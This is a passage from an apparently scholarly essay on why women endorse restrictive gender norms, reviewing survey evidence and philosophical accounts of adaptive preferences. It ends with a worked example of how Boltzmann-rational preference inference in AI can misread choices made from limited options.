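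Blaydes and Linzer accept that reverse causation could affect their result, since fundamentalist women who marry may be less inclined than secular women to look for work afterwards. They reply that this would not explain why some women are fundamentalist in the first place. Reverse causation also yields no predictions about education, social class, national poverty or the wage gap, while their own theory does.

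The reply is only partly convincing. Reverse causation can account for part of the link between a belief and joblessness without explaining where the belief came from. Upbringing could explain that, since girls in poor countries get less schooling and may hear fewer objections to what their parents teach them. Even the wage gap could result from the norm. Where most people think a wife's place is at home, employers may pay women less and families may train them for lesser jobs.

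Blaydes and Linzer make the problem worse by coding unemployed women and housewives as one category. A housewife may be at home because she thinks she should be, but an unemployed woman wants a job and cannot get one, so conviction has not kept her out of the labour market. If unemployed women were as likely as housewives to be fundamentalist, reverse causation would look much less plausible.

Researchers can also look for changes in women's prospects that are unrelated to their beliefs, as Shofia did using foreign demand for Indonesian exports, or interview the same women more than once. Saha, Yadav and Saha (2024) used repeated interviews from Egypt to study how marriage and parenthood affect views about gender roles. Women became significantly more conservative after they married but did not change comparably after having a child. Men did not change significantly after either event.

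These women's upbringing did not change when they married, so it alone cannot explain the shift. The strategic reading can explain it if marriage makes a woman more dependent on her husband, since rules that oblige him to provide for her then benefit her more. Husbands do not usually become dependent in the same way, and their views stayed the same. But a wife's views might also shift because she wants to please her new relatives, because her husband persuades her, or because living a certain way leads her to approve of it.

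The Egyptian women became more conservative after marrying, which fits poorly with the idea that women adopt conservative views to attract suitors. A woman with that motive should sound most conservative before the wedding and could relax afterwards. The Egyptian result is fairly good evidence that women's support for restrictive norms responds to their circumstances, but much weaker evidence that this response is a form of bargaining.

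### Hardship and the afterlife

Economic hardship could also make people more sympathetic to religious conservatism without any bargain between the sexes. In *Poverty and Divine Rewards*, Grewal, Jamal and colleagues argue that people under economic strain look to God for compensation after death. Islam teaches that good deeds such as prayer and charity earn this reward, and Islamist parties present a vote for them as another good deed. Before Tunisia's 2011 election, Rached Ghannouchi, leader of the Islamist party Ennahda, told voters that God wanted them to choose the party that would protect their faith.

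Surveys of Arab countries show a link between poverty and trust in Islamist parties. In Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, the poorest people were 40 to 50 percentage points more likely than the richest to trust the main Islamist party, after adjusting for age, sex, religion and marriage. Across nine Arab countries, the gap was about 15 points. Another possible explanation is that Islamist groups often run clinics and charities that poor people rely on.

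Grewal and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments in Tunisia. They made some participants, chosen at random, feel economic strain, and found that these people trusted Ennahda more and were more likely to say they would vote for it. Because of the random assignment, participants' earlier beliefs cannot explain the difference. The researchers also used a second treatment to change people's desire for divine reward directly, so that they could test whether strain worked through that desire, and they concluded that it did.

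We could call a vote cast for a reward in heaven strategic, but it is not part of a patriarchal bargain, since neither a husband nor a mother-in-law provides the reward. The experiments also measured support for a party, Ennahda, which a woman could trust because she thinks it honest or pious while still rejecting the idea that wives should obey. So the experiments do not show that hardship makes anyone endorse a restrictive gender norm, but they do show that we should not assume that poor women who support a movement defending such norms are seeking a husband's protection.

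If hardship works through hope of heaven, it should affect men as much as women, and a family's poverty should matter at least as much as the wife's own lack of a job. If women are bargaining for male support, hardship should affect mainly women, and their own lack of a job should matter more than their family's poverty. Blaydes and Linzer's finding that joblessness mattered more than class among women favours the bargaining explanation. It does not settle the question, because economic strain means having too little for one's needs and expectations, and a jobless woman in a middle-class family with no money of her own may feel that strain keenly.

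### Chastity and husbands' authority

To find out whether women support some parts of a norm but not others, researchers have to ask about each part separately. *Complicating Patriarchy* (Charles, Friedland and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous online survey that did this with 6,592 Muslim Facebook users in Algeria, Egypt, Pakistan, Palestine, Tunisia and Turkey. Two of the survey's questions were about women's chastity and two were about a husband's authority over his wife.

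| Statement | Share who agreed | Odds that a man agreed, compared with a similar woman | More support among people who pray daily and fast? | Did having a job make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman should be a virgin when she marries | About 80% | About the same | Yes | No |
| Women should wear the hijab | About 80% | About the same | Yes | No |
| The husband should decide whether his wife works | 45% | Nearly 5 times as high | No | No |
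| A husband may beat his wife if persuasion fails | 18% | About 4 times as high | No | No |

Women backed the chastity norms about as often as men did, but they were far less willing to accept a husband's authority. This is roughly what we would expect if women were bargaining. Charles and colleagues suggest that women may support chastity norms because a reputation for modesty can bring them a better marriage and some protection from harassment. A woman gains nothing from her husband's right to beat her, and his right to forbid her to work can deprive her of a source of income.

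The researchers also used the same kind of model as Blaydes and Linzer to look for groups with similar answers, and found three. The largest, with 45% of respondents, supported both chastity and husbands' authority, although about two thirds of its members disapproved of wife-beating. Another 38% supported chastity but rejected husbands' authority, and 17% rejected both. No group accepted husbands' authority while rejecting chastity. Women were much less likely than men to belong to the group that supported both.

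This is a problem for the assumption that Muslim women absorb a single set of patriarchal rules. It is also a slight problem for Kandiyoti, who describes wives as offering submissiveness and propriety in return for protection. Many of the women in this survey endorsed propriety but refused submissiveness. They may have been hoping for better terms than the ones she describes, or they may have backed chastity for religious reasons, with no bargain in mind.

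The answers about religion favour the religious explanation. People who prayed daily and fasted through Ramadan were more likely to support the hijab and virgin brides, but no more likely to support husbands' authority. People who read the Quran literally, or wanted Islamic law to be the only law, gave more support to all four statements. Even among these strict believers, women were less likely than men to think that their religion gives husbands such power. Both interest and conviction may influence these women's answers, since a devout woman who wants to keep her job has good reason to examine whether God really requires her husband's permission.

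The finding about jobs is the clearest evidence against the strategic reading in any of these surveys. Women with jobs can more easily do without a husband's protection, so on that reading they should support the norms less, but having a job made no detectable difference to any of the four answers. Two features of the survey weaken this evidence. The estimate combines men and women, which could hide an effect among women, the only group for which the strategic reading predicts one. Facebook users in these countries are also younger and better educated than other people. A student without a job may expect to find a good one soon, and her prospects should influence her more than her present wage. College attendance is perhaps a better measure of prospects. People who had attended college were less likely to support the hijab and a husband's control over his wife's work, though college may also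 have changed their ideas.

*Moralized Patriarchy in Kazakhstan* (Zabirova, 2026) reports a similar mixture of views in a country with a Soviet past. A survey of 8,101 people there found support for women's education and participation in public life, alongside the belief that men should have priority in earning and authority in the family. Zabirova calls this "moralized patriarchy" because people defend men's priority in terms of duty, care and family harmony and do not see it as domination. Traditional views were more common among men, older people, villagers, the very religious and people in the south and west, and less common among people with higher education.

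A woman could reasonably want this combination. Education improves her prospects, while a husband who accepts that earning is his duty gives her something to fall back on. Zabirova gives more weight to moral ideas, but Kandiyoti's bargainers might also speak of duty, since a wife who wants her husband to provide for her has reason to call it his duty. Village and city women also differ in both their job prospects and what their neighbours taught them. The Kazakh survey therefore counts against the view that schooling and city life simply do away with such norms, but it does little to show whether women support them as a bargain or because they believe in them.

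### Veiling where women have a choice

*Patterns of Veiling Among Muslim Women* (Diwan and Klugman, 2016) uses interviews that Gallup carried out in 2010 in 18 Muslim-majority countries and territories. On average, 82% of Muslim women said they wore a headscarf in public. The share ranged from 43% in Tunisia to 99% in Egypt, Pakistan and Somaliland.

Where nearly all women veil, Diwan and Klugman found that a woman's circumstances made little difference to whether she veiled. They found no link there even between veiling and religiosity, and they suspect that social pressure leaves women with hardly any choice. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a veil there about whether the woman wearing it is devout, bargaining or afraid. Countries where many women go bareheaded, such as Tunisia, Turkey, Lebanon and Indonesia, are more informative. There, women who were older, married, poorer,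 less educated or more religious were more likely to veil, and women with jobs were less likely to. The contrast was starkest in Turkey, where 97% of women with no education and no job veiled, but only 13% of highly educated urban women with jobs did.

This supports the strategic reading less strongly than it first appears to, because the Turkish comparison changes education, employment and residence all at once. Reverse causation is again a problem, because a woman who disapproves of mixing with men may both veil and stay at home.

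Diwan and Klugman tried to separate two possible links between veiling and work. One was bargaining within the household, in which an educated woman has more power at home and so can insist on working and on going without a veil. The other was signalling, in which a veil reassures people about a woman who works among men. Each seemed to fit different women in the countries where veiling was less common.

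- Women with little education who veiled were less likely than other women to work.
- Among women with secondary education, those who veiled were more likely to work than those who did not.
- Women with higher education were likely to work whether they veiled or not.

So a veil may help a secretary take a job that a university graduate could take without one. This agrees with Shofia's finding that formal jobs increased veiling in Indonesia. Diwan and Klugman found that women who veiled were more likely to work in Indonesia but less likely to work in Malaysia. Such differences should make us wary of any single account of how veiling affects women's employment.

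Safety may be another practical reason. In cities, women who had been assaulted or mugged in the past year had almost three times the odds of veiling. Diwan and Klugman take this to mean that women veil to avoid another attack. That is plausible, but the poll doesn't show which came first, and women in rough neighbourhoods may be more likely both to be assaulted and to veil.

When Gallup asked women why they veiled, more than four fifths gave a religious or cultural reason. They could pick only one answer, so a woman who veils because God commands it, and also because men on the bus then leave her alone, could not report the second reason. We should also be careful about dismissing the reason she gave. In the four countries where Gallup asked about religion and law (Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Turkey), women who wanted Islamic law to be a source of legislation were more likely to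 veil than equally religious women who did not. The link was stronger among educated women. These women have better prospects than most, and many of them probably veil out of political or religious conviction, like the educated fundamentalists who puzzled Blaydes and Linzer.

The Gallup study therefore moderately supports the strategic reading for women with a middling education, and somewhat more strongly supports conviction as the explanation for the most educated women. Both conclusions are limited to how women dress and don't cover what they think is right.

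### When inequality looks permanent

Women might also support men's advantages because they see no prospect of ending them. *A Large-Scale Test of the Reality Constraint and Ingroup Bias Accounts* (Owuamalam, Caricati and Bonetti, 2024) examined this idea using World Values Survey answers given by 157,019 women in 91 nations between 1981 and 2020. It measured support for male privilege with three statements: that men make better political leaders, that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, and that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

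The researchers tested two explanations. One is that a woman who is proud of her nation may favour its ways of doing things, including its arrangements between men and women. The other is that women come to see large and lasting inequality as a fact of life and accept it. They compare this to a football team near the bottom of the league, which admits its position because it accepts the rules. The psychologist John Jost has objected that women and poor people do not feel as if they "played" and "lost". His objection has force, since a girl who never went to school did not enter any contest.

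The researchers measured lasting inequality by averaging each country's scores across years on two United Nations indices, which compare men and women in areas such as health, education and work. Women supported male privilege more in more unequal countries, even after adjustments for national wealth, household income and political views. This was also true among women on the political left.

National pride mattered much less. In more equal countries, very proud women scored only about 0.02 higher than less proud women on a scale of support from 0 to 1. In unequal countries the difference disappeared. Owuamalam and colleagues think that women in those countries accept the existing order regardless of how they feel about the nation. National pride may be one reason women support male privilege, but a difference this small cannot explain much of that support.

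The link with inequality is more substantial, but several explanations fit it. Women in very unequal countries usually have worse exit options, so they have more to gain from a bargain. They also grow up around more people who believe men should be privileged. Some may have stopped wanting what they couldn't have, like Elster's fox. Attitudes could also contribute to the inequality, since women will hold fewer jobs in a country where most people think men should have them first. Owuamalam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure women's motives and cannot establish causes. Their result supports the general idea that endorsement reflects circumstances, but gives hardly any reason to prefer bargaining over the other explanations.

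Two of their other findings bear more directly on the strategic reading. Women in poorer households supported male privilege more, as a bargaining theorist might expect. But household income includes what a husband earns, so it is a weak measure of what his wife could live on without him. The link was also no stronger in unequal countries, where a poor woman probably has the fewest ways to support herself.

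The second finding is evidence against the strategic reading. On one of the two indices, women supported male privilege more when their position was better than their country's average over the years. If their support were strategic, better options should have reduced it. The researchers suggest that progress may make the system seem fairer, or give women hope that it will correct itself. They advise caution because the other index showed no reliable change. The survey also questioned different women in each round, so we cannot tell whether anyone changed her mind.

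The researchers averaged the three statements, but analysing them separately might have allowed a better test. A housewife can gain from her husband's prior claim to a job, but she gains nothing obvious from thinking that men make better political leaders, and her daughter loses if university is mainly for boys. If women without prospects of their own agreed more than other women with the statement about jobs, but not with those about politicians or universities, bargaining would explain the pattern well. If they agreed more with all three, upbringing or resignation would be the more natural explanation.

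### Older women

The wish to protect a position already earned, one of the three motives for supporting a norm, should be strongest among older women. The survey results on age are mixed. Traditional views were more common among older people in Kazakhstan, and older women were more likely to veil in the countries where veiling was less widespread. But in Charles and colleagues' survey of Facebook users, older people were less likely to support the hijab or a husband's right to beat his wife.

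Like the Ipsos figures on older women, these comparisons do not refute Kandiyoti's account of the life cycle, because age is a poor measure of authority over a daughter-in-law. Older women may also remember a time when fewer women veiled. To test the account, researchers would need to compare women of the same age and schooling, some who live with a son's wife and some who don't. If those who do were more supportive of wifely obedience, but not of restrictions that give them no power at home, Kandiyoti's explanation would be much better supported.

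## How much moral weight a strategic endorsement carries

Suppose we knew for certain that Farida's only reason for saying wives should obey is that obedience is her best route to a secure marriage. People could still draw different conclusions from her statement. A neighbour might conclude that obedience is good for her, a preacher that the norm is fair, since even women defend it, and a legislator that the state should leave it alone.

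The neighbour's conclusion is the easiest to defend. Begon argues in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that even when people's choices are a good guide to their interests, they can be a poor guide to what justice entitles them to. She gives the example of a disabled person who stays away from university because universities exclude and mistreat disabled people. Staying away may well be best for her, given what universities are like. But we can't infer from her choice that education is unimportant, or that she has freely given it up and universities need not change.

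Farida's choice is likewise good evidence that professing obedience serves her better than living on a wage of 40, but it is very little evidence of whether the norm is fair. At that wage, professing obedience was worth 10 more to her than refusing. If the wage fell to 10, it would be worth 40 more, and her reason to defend the norm would be four times as strong, though the norm would be no fairer. The preacher should therefore not take comfort from how firmly she supports it.

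A reformer can still learn something about the norm from her endorsement. If she defends obedience because it comes with a husband's duty to provide, anyone who wants to abolish obedience should think about how to replace that duty.

### The best of the options she has

Some philosophers cite women like Farida to argue against preference utilitarianism, the version on which satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, much as Elster used the fox and the grapes against utilitarianism. Harriet Baber replied to them in a 2007 article, and her *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) develops the reply by distinguishing preferences from desires.

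A preference, unlike a desire, compares two things. On Baber's definition, a woman prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. She need not long for x, or even have heard of it. A student who signs up for Spanish may prefer Sanskrit without knowing that Sanskrit exists. Getting what she prefers makes a person better off than the alternative would have, but she may still be badly off, since almost any situation is better than some other.

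Baber applies this to Vasanti, the woman with an abusive husband whom Nussbaum interviewed, and ranks her options from best to worst:

1. A home and basic necessities, without beatings.
2. A home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings.
3. No home or necessities, and no beatings.

Vasanti preferred a home away from her husband to a home with him, and preferred either to having no home. She stayed with him because she reasonably believed that only the last two were open to her. When she left, her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she got the home she had wanted most. The same preferences explain why she stayed and why she left. On Baber's theory, she was badly off throughout the marriage because she lacked something she would have preferred, and people who could have offered her a home had a reason to do so. Her case therefore doesn't refute the theory.

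Baber accepts that oppression or danger can change what people prefer, but thinks this is rare. She describes the bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973, who became attached to their captors. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. The hostages turned down a chance of rescue, whereas the women in Nussbaum's cases took better options when they believed they could get them.

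This contrast is useful, but it doesn't always show whether a preference was there all along. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who began to demand clean water after a government programme encouraged them to. She thinks the programme changed their preferences, while Baber thinks they learned from it what they could realistically get. Either could explain their demands. Supplying water to a village that had not had the programme, and seeing whether the women used it, would be more informative. They surely would use it, so Baber is probably right about water.

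Baber's argument is weaker for moral claims. A survey she cites found that in 19 countries, a third or more of women agree that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. Baber suspects that many of them are reporting the local rules, because they have never had reason to distinguish what the rules allow from what is right. She points out that the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. Learning about other ways of life might well have changed women's answers, but the laws may also have changed, or women may have become more careful about what they told interviewers.

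### A woman who would keep the norm

Maryam, who believes that God requires wives to obey, is a harder test for Baber than Farida is. Suppose Maryam gets a well-paid job, knows women who live independently, and has heard the arguments against wifely obedience, but still obeys.

Baber concedes that some women might be fully informed and still prefer a code that subordinates women and lets husbands beat wives who disobey. Her theory, preference utilitarianism, implies that such a woman is better off living by the code than without it. We could object to the code for other people's sake, but the theory gives us no way to say that she is wrong about her own good.

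Many readers will accept this when the norm only requires Maryam to defer to her husband about where they live, but fewer will if it allows him to beat her. Baber's reply works well for women who are bargaining, because they would take something better if they could. However, it gives no objection to a norm that a well-informed woman sincerely prefers. Anyone who thinks beatings are bad for her regardless of what she prefers needs a different theory of what is good for her.

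Begon gives an example that falls between Farida and Maryam. A woman gave up her dream of being a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. If she would reject his view that women are not cut out for science, her present indifference to science is a poor guide to her interests. But if she has absorbed his view so thoroughly that she says he was right even after learning what he did, Begon thinks her preferences may be a good guide to her current interests. They still can't show that she had no right to a fair chance at science.

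The answer may also depend on when in a person's life we ask. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another, because some experiences transform us. A woman of fifty who has built her life around serving her family might lose most of what she cares about if she gave it up, even if another life would have suited her better at fifteen. That is a reason to leave her alone, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to bring up her granddaughter the same way.

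### A list of what everyone should be able to do

Nussbaum's answer is to stop relying on preferences in certain central areas of life. She lists capabilities, which are things everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, being healthy, playing, and planning one's own life. When people have got used to going without one of these, their preference for going without it does not count in deciding what society should provide, although an equally habitual preference for having it does.

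Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, tries to work out the theory behind Nussbaum's objection to adaptive preferences. Nussbaum can't object to all adaptation, because a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to reality and is better off for it. To distinguish the child from a woman who stops expecting medical care, Nussbaum needs an account of what people have a right to expect, and her list of central capabilities provides it.

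People are free to turn down the opportunities on the list. A person who fasts for religious reasons eats as little as a person who is starving, but only the first could eat if she wanted to. Under Nussbaum's theory, Maryam should have a real opportunity to earn a living, but she could still stay at home. Farida would welcome that opportunity, so in her case the list matches her preferences.

Terlazzo sees a problem with Nussbaum's idea of a real opportunity. A child who has books still isn't capable of reading until she has learned how. Some other capabilities seem to require more than a skill. It is hard to see how a woman could be capable of living as other people's equal if she doesn't think she is their equal. But then Maryam may have to agree with Nussbaum about the value of equality before Nussbaum can say she has freely declined it. Nussbaum doesn't say this, but Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's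 remarks about emotional barriers support it.

Terlazzo therefore accuses the theory of a kind of disrespect, because it lets people act on their convictions but doesn't treat them as authorities on their own good when they disagree with the list. She imagines coming to think it wrong for women to attend school, though she grew up where girls were expected to go. If Nussbaum calls that preference adaptive, she is judging it only by its content, since Terlazzo had good opportunities. If Nussbaum doesn't, she treats Terlazzo better than a woman who holds the same view but grew up without a school. Even if that woman later goes to school, thinks the matter over and keeps her view, the theory will still class it as adaptive, so she loses her standing to speak about the deprivation because she suffered it.

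This objection is serious against a government that announces which beliefs about the good life are true, but less so against one that uses the list to decide what to pay for. Officials can build a girls' school without telling Maryam that her convictions are false, and Terlazzo accepts that democracies often adopt rules that some citizens disagree with. Baber raises the more practical problem that a right to a life of normal length doesn't settle whether a government or aid agency should spend its money on keeping old people alive in rich countries or young people in poor ones.

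### Working out the good together

Serene Khader also thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but she would have outsiders settle the details in discussion with the women concerned. She calls this approach "deliberative perfectionism" in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). It starts from a vague, minimal idea of flourishing meant to be acceptable in any culture.

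Khader argues that public institutions should try to change "inappropriately adaptive preferences". She defines these as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the woman might give up after scrutiny and in better conditions.

Farida clearly meets the last condition, since a better wage would change her answer. She may also meet the second, if women in her town who do not marry risk poverty. The first depends on what obedience involves. She can flourish if it means letting her husband choose the furniture, but perhaps not if it means letting him decide whether she may see a doctor.

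Ann Cudd's review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders against. They may mistake the best of a bad set of options for what a woman really wants. They may think she neglects her own good when she is giving up one part of it to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks catching HIV because she would lose her income and physical safety if she angered her husband. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

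Khader concedes that some people may not prefer to flourish even after this discussion. Maryam could be one of them, if obedience deprives her of something basic, and she probably fails the third condition because nobody expects her to change her mind. Khader's test then gives no reason to call her preference adaptive, although the preference may be as bad for her as for a woman open to persuasion.

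Terlazzo proposes judging the options a woman has rather than the preferences she ends up with. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) develops this into an account of autonomy. As Begon summarises it, a woman should reflect on her preferences when she has alternatives that are valuable and "live", meaning she can imagine herself taking them given her present values and ambitions. The account covers only preferences that are central to her plans or her sense of who she is. A factory job might not be a live option for Farida if no woman she knows has ever had one.

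On Terlazzo's account, Farida's preference is suspect until she has a decent alternative she can take seriously. Once she has one and has thought about it, we should accept her answer, even if it is that wives should obey. We should accept Maryam's answer for the same reason. The account still requires controversial judgements about the good, because someone has to decide which alternatives are valuable. But it requires them when we decide what to offer a woman, not when we decide whether to believe her. An offer Maryam doesn't want harms her much less than officials who refuse to take her at her word.

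### When one good costs another

A forced trade-off is a choice in which a person can have one basic good only by giving up another. Khader counts such choices as a type of adaptive preference, but Jenson (2018) argues against this in *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*. In Jenson's example, a mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she cannot feed her, and the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good for the girl.

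The mother has neither reasoned badly nor overlooked anything. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* reserves the term "adaptive preference" for psychological traits that lead people into irrational or uninformed decisions that perpetuate their own oppression. One reason for this narrow use is that the remedies differ. The mother needs food, not help with her thinking. Another is the risk of testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. An aid worker who thinks the mother's preferences are distorted may not believe her when she says there is nothing to eat.

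Khader can reply that when a choice is rational, she already recommends changing only the conditions. Cudd asks in her review why we should then call the preference adaptive at all, since there is nothing wrong with it, and her objection seems right. The dispute is partly about a word, but aid workers and officials will act on that word. If they hear that a mother has an adaptive preference, they may well plan a discussion group for her.

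The broader lesson is to ask what has adapted. Baber distinguishes preferences from desires, and mistakes of fact from ignorance of other moral codes. Begon distinguishes what people choose from what they would prefer if they had better options, and both from distorted values. Together these distinctions give four cases.

| What has adapted | Example | What might help | What the help would do to her |
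|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | She professes obedience but would rather not | A job, money or somewhere to live | Let her act on the preferences she already has |
| Her beliefs | She wrongly thinks no woman can live on a factory wage | Information she has reason to trust | Correct a mistake that she would want to correct |
| Her desires | She has stopped wanting to study | A chance to try it | Revive a desire, and cause frustration if the chance disappears |
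| Her values | She thinks women have no claim to an education | Discussion, along with real opportunities | Change how she sees herself, and perhaps how she gets on with her family |

Baber thinks that poor women need money and public goods, such as roads, electricity and policing. She calls programmes that try to raise their consciousness wasteful and humiliating. Begon agrees that better options are enough when a woman has adapted only her choices. But if a woman has learned that university is not for people like her, she may not take up a free place. Begon thinks she will also need help to see why university could be valuable and to picture herself there.

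We often can't tell whether a woman supports a restrictive norm because she has few alternatives or because she believes she deserves no better. It seems better to begin by offering her options, because we can more easily discover if we've misjudged the problem. If places at a college stay empty, something other than a lack of options is holding women back. If we begin with lectures on self-worth, a woman who only needed a wage may politely agree with everything she hears, and we may not notice our mistake.

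### What a ban takes away

Narayan draws a policy argument from the fact that women bargain. If a woman veils because it is the best she can do, a state that bans the veil removes the option she chose without adding another. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a woman values going out in a burqa at 50, staying at home at 30, and going out without a burqa at only 20, because her neighbours would think badly of her. Under a ban, she stays at home and is 20 points worse off. The Pirzada woman who slips out to the cinema would also lose her disguise.

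These numbers hold only if her neighbours go on judging unveiled women as before. But if everybody has to unveil, going out unveiled may stop being shameful. If that raised the value of going out unveiled to 60, the woman would gain 10 from the ban, because the law would have removed a stigma that she could not remove by herself. This might happen where most people were already tired of the norm. It is much less likely in a minority that sees the ban as an attack, where a woman who stayed at home might earn even more respect. Narayan's argument is therefore strongest against bans that an unpopular government imposes on people who distrust it.

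Appeals to autonomy will not settle the matter, because both sides make them. The political theorist Deveaux observes that supporters of restrictions on headscarves and face veils tend to rely on a substantive conception of autonomy, which looks at the content of a choice, while their opponents use a different conception to argue against state interference.

In *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, Chambers (2007) is more willing than Narayan to involve the state. She looks at women's choices in liberal societies, such as cosmetic surgery, and asks whether a practice disadvantages women and whether social influence leads them into it. When both are true, she thinks an injustice is likely and state intervention is warranted. Many patriarchal bargains would meet both conditions. But the state can intervene without punishing women for complying. It can prosecute a husband who threatens his wife for going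 out unveiled, or fund jobs that women can reach safely. Either would give women another option and leave them free to wear the veil.

### Other women's losses

Narayan's argument is most persuasive when the woman who strikes the bargain also bears its burdens. But a mother-in-law benefits from the work and obedience of her son's wife, who had no part in the bargain. Cudd suggests that Khader could have used a similar point in her hardest cases. Even if a woman can't be persuaded that a norm is bad for her, she may reinforce the oppression of others by following it.

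We cannot settle the conflict by adding up preferences. In the earlier example, when a reform freed brides from their mothers-in-law, the bride gained 7 and the older woman lost 312, so a simple sum would favour keeping the system. Baber says that her theory does not determine who should gain and who should lose. Deciding that requires a further principle of fairness, and one she mentions is to judge a society by how its worst-off member is doing. That would usually favour the bride, unless the reform left the older woman destitute.

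A pension that the mother-in-law valued at 25 a year would fully compensate her for her loss. She has some claim to one, since she submitted for twenty years expecting security later. But her claim is on the family and the society that set those terms, and the bride doesn't owe her obedience as repayment, because the bride took nothing from her.

Women who refuse the norm are harmed less visibly, since each woman who complies makes it very slightly harder for them to find a husband. It would be unreasonable to ask a woman who complies to give up her own security to avoid so small an effect. Insulting a neighbour who goes out to work does more damage and is usually easier to avoid. We can respect a woman's decision to follow a norm, and understand why she praises it in front of her in-laws, without equally respecting her efforts to enforce it on others.

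Some women enforce a norm out of fear, like the grandmother who worries about the neighbours. Her fear makes her less blameworthy, but the girl she scolds still loses her freedom to go out.

### A mother who marries her daughter early

Rehana is a widow with a fourteen-year-old daughter, Mina. She cannot earn enough to feed them both, and a farmer with some land has offered to marry the girl. Rehana accepts and tells her neighbours that early marriage keeps girls safe.

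BMJ's *Before we judge the preference* (2026) was written for medical ethics, but its advice also applies to Rehana. It recommends asking, before accepting or rejecting a preference, how the preference came to make sense in the person's circumstances, whether she has realistic alternatives, and what would have to change for other options to become livable. Rehana's preference makes sense because she is short of food. School may be free, but it isn't a realistic alternative if Mina can't eat there. A monthly payment, or school meals and a little grain to take home, might be enough to make it one.

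She may also be wrong about the security that marriage offers. *Child Brides*, a study of India, found that girls who married before puberty had lower-quality husbands than girls who married after it. The girls who married earlier may have come from poorer families, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting would have got any particular girl a better husband, and Mina may already be past puberty. But the finding gives Rehana a reason to learn more about the farmer.

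Now suppose that Rehana finds steady work and can feed Mina easily, but still wants the marriage. Jenson's example closely resembles Rehana's first situation, but the other philosophers were not writing about a case like hers, so these verdicts are applications of their theories.

| | Rehana cannot feed Mina | Rehana can feed Mina and still wants the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Baber | Rehana would prefer Mina fed and unmarried, so give her money | The marriage may satisfy Rehana's preference, but Mina's preferences count too |
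| Nussbaum | Mina lacks opportunities that she has a right to | The same |
| Khader | An adaptive preference, but only the conditions need to change | Adaptive only if Rehana might still change her mind |
| Terlazzo | Suspect, because Rehana has no decent alternative | Rehana's own view, if she has reflected on the alternatives |
| Jenson | A forced trade-off and not an adaptive preference | Adaptive if it rests on ignorance or bad reasoning |
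| Begon | May be the best Rehana can do, but no evidence that justice has been done | Still no evidence about what Mina has a right to |

While Rehana is poor, the theories agree that she needs help feeding her daughter, though they disagree about what to call her preference. Once she has an income, their conclusions differ. Nussbaum's verdict stays the same because it depends on Mina's opportunities, not on what her mother thinks. Khader and Terlazzo both consider Rehana's state of mind and may conclude that her preference is not adaptive. That would be a reason to respect her views about her own life, but it would not entitle her to decide that Mina will leave school and marry. To protect Mina, both theories need a separate principle about harm to other people.

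We also need to know what Mina wants. *Conceptualising coercion in child/forced marriage through an intersectional lens* (Anitha and Gupte, 2025) examines the emotional and physical force that parents in the United States use to make minors marry, so we shouldn't take a mother's word that her daughter agrees. We also shouldn't assume that the girl has no say. *Using mixed methods to correct stubborn misconceptions about child marriage* (Schaffnit and Urassa) objects to the stereotype that girls who marry before eighteen never have agency in the decision. Mina might want the marriage because she is hungry, likes the farmer, or is tired of sharing a room with her mother.

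Narayan's objection to bans applies while Rehana is poor. If the state forbids the marriage and does nothing else, Mina may go hungry, or Rehana may marry her off in secret. Once they have enough to eat, the objection is much weaker. A law that makes Mina wait until she is eighteen mainly restricts Rehana and the farmer. Mina can still marry him in four years if she wants to, but if she marries now and regrets it, she may find it very hard to leave him or go back to school.

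## How an AI can misread a choice made from few options

An AI that had only the record of Mina's marriage, or only Rehana's remark to her neighbours that early marriage keeps girls safe, might infer that Rehana thinks fourteen is a good age to marry. Neither source would show that Rehana could not feed her daughter, and the AI would need to know what else she could have chosen to judge what her choice reveals about her values.

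### Working backwards from a choice

AI systems that learn what people want usually rely on a model of how people choose. The most common one in AI alignment, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics. It assumes that people tend to pick what they value more, but not always:

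P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × V(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × V(c′, θ))

- P(c | θ, C) is the probability that a person chooses option c, if the hypothesis θ describes her values correctly and C is her option set.
- V(c, θ) is how much c is worth to her if θ is right.
- β is the "rationality parameter". At zero she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the closer she comes to always choosing the best option.
- exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
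- Σ means that we add up the terms for every option c′ in C, including the one she chose.

The system then works backwards from the choice to the values, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) = P(c | θ, C) × P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′, C) × P(θ′)

P(θ) is how probable the hypothesis was before the choice, and P(θ | c, C) is how probable it is afterwards. This time the sum is over all hypotheses θ′. A choice therefore supports whichever hypothesis made that choice more likely. Both formulas contain C, so a system that uses them must know or assume the person's option set.

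### Seclusion with security

In an invented case, Zainab lives in seclusion and has a secure home. An AI considers two hypotheses about her, which it initially thinks are equally probable. Under hypothesis A, she values seclusion at +2 and security at +1. Under hypothesis B, she dislikes seclusion (−1) but values security at +3. The rationality parameter is 1.

| Option | Worth under hypothesis A | Worth under hypothesis B |
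|---|---|---|
| Seclusion with security | 3 | 2 |
| Freedom with security | 1 | 3 |
| Freedom without security | 0 | 0 |

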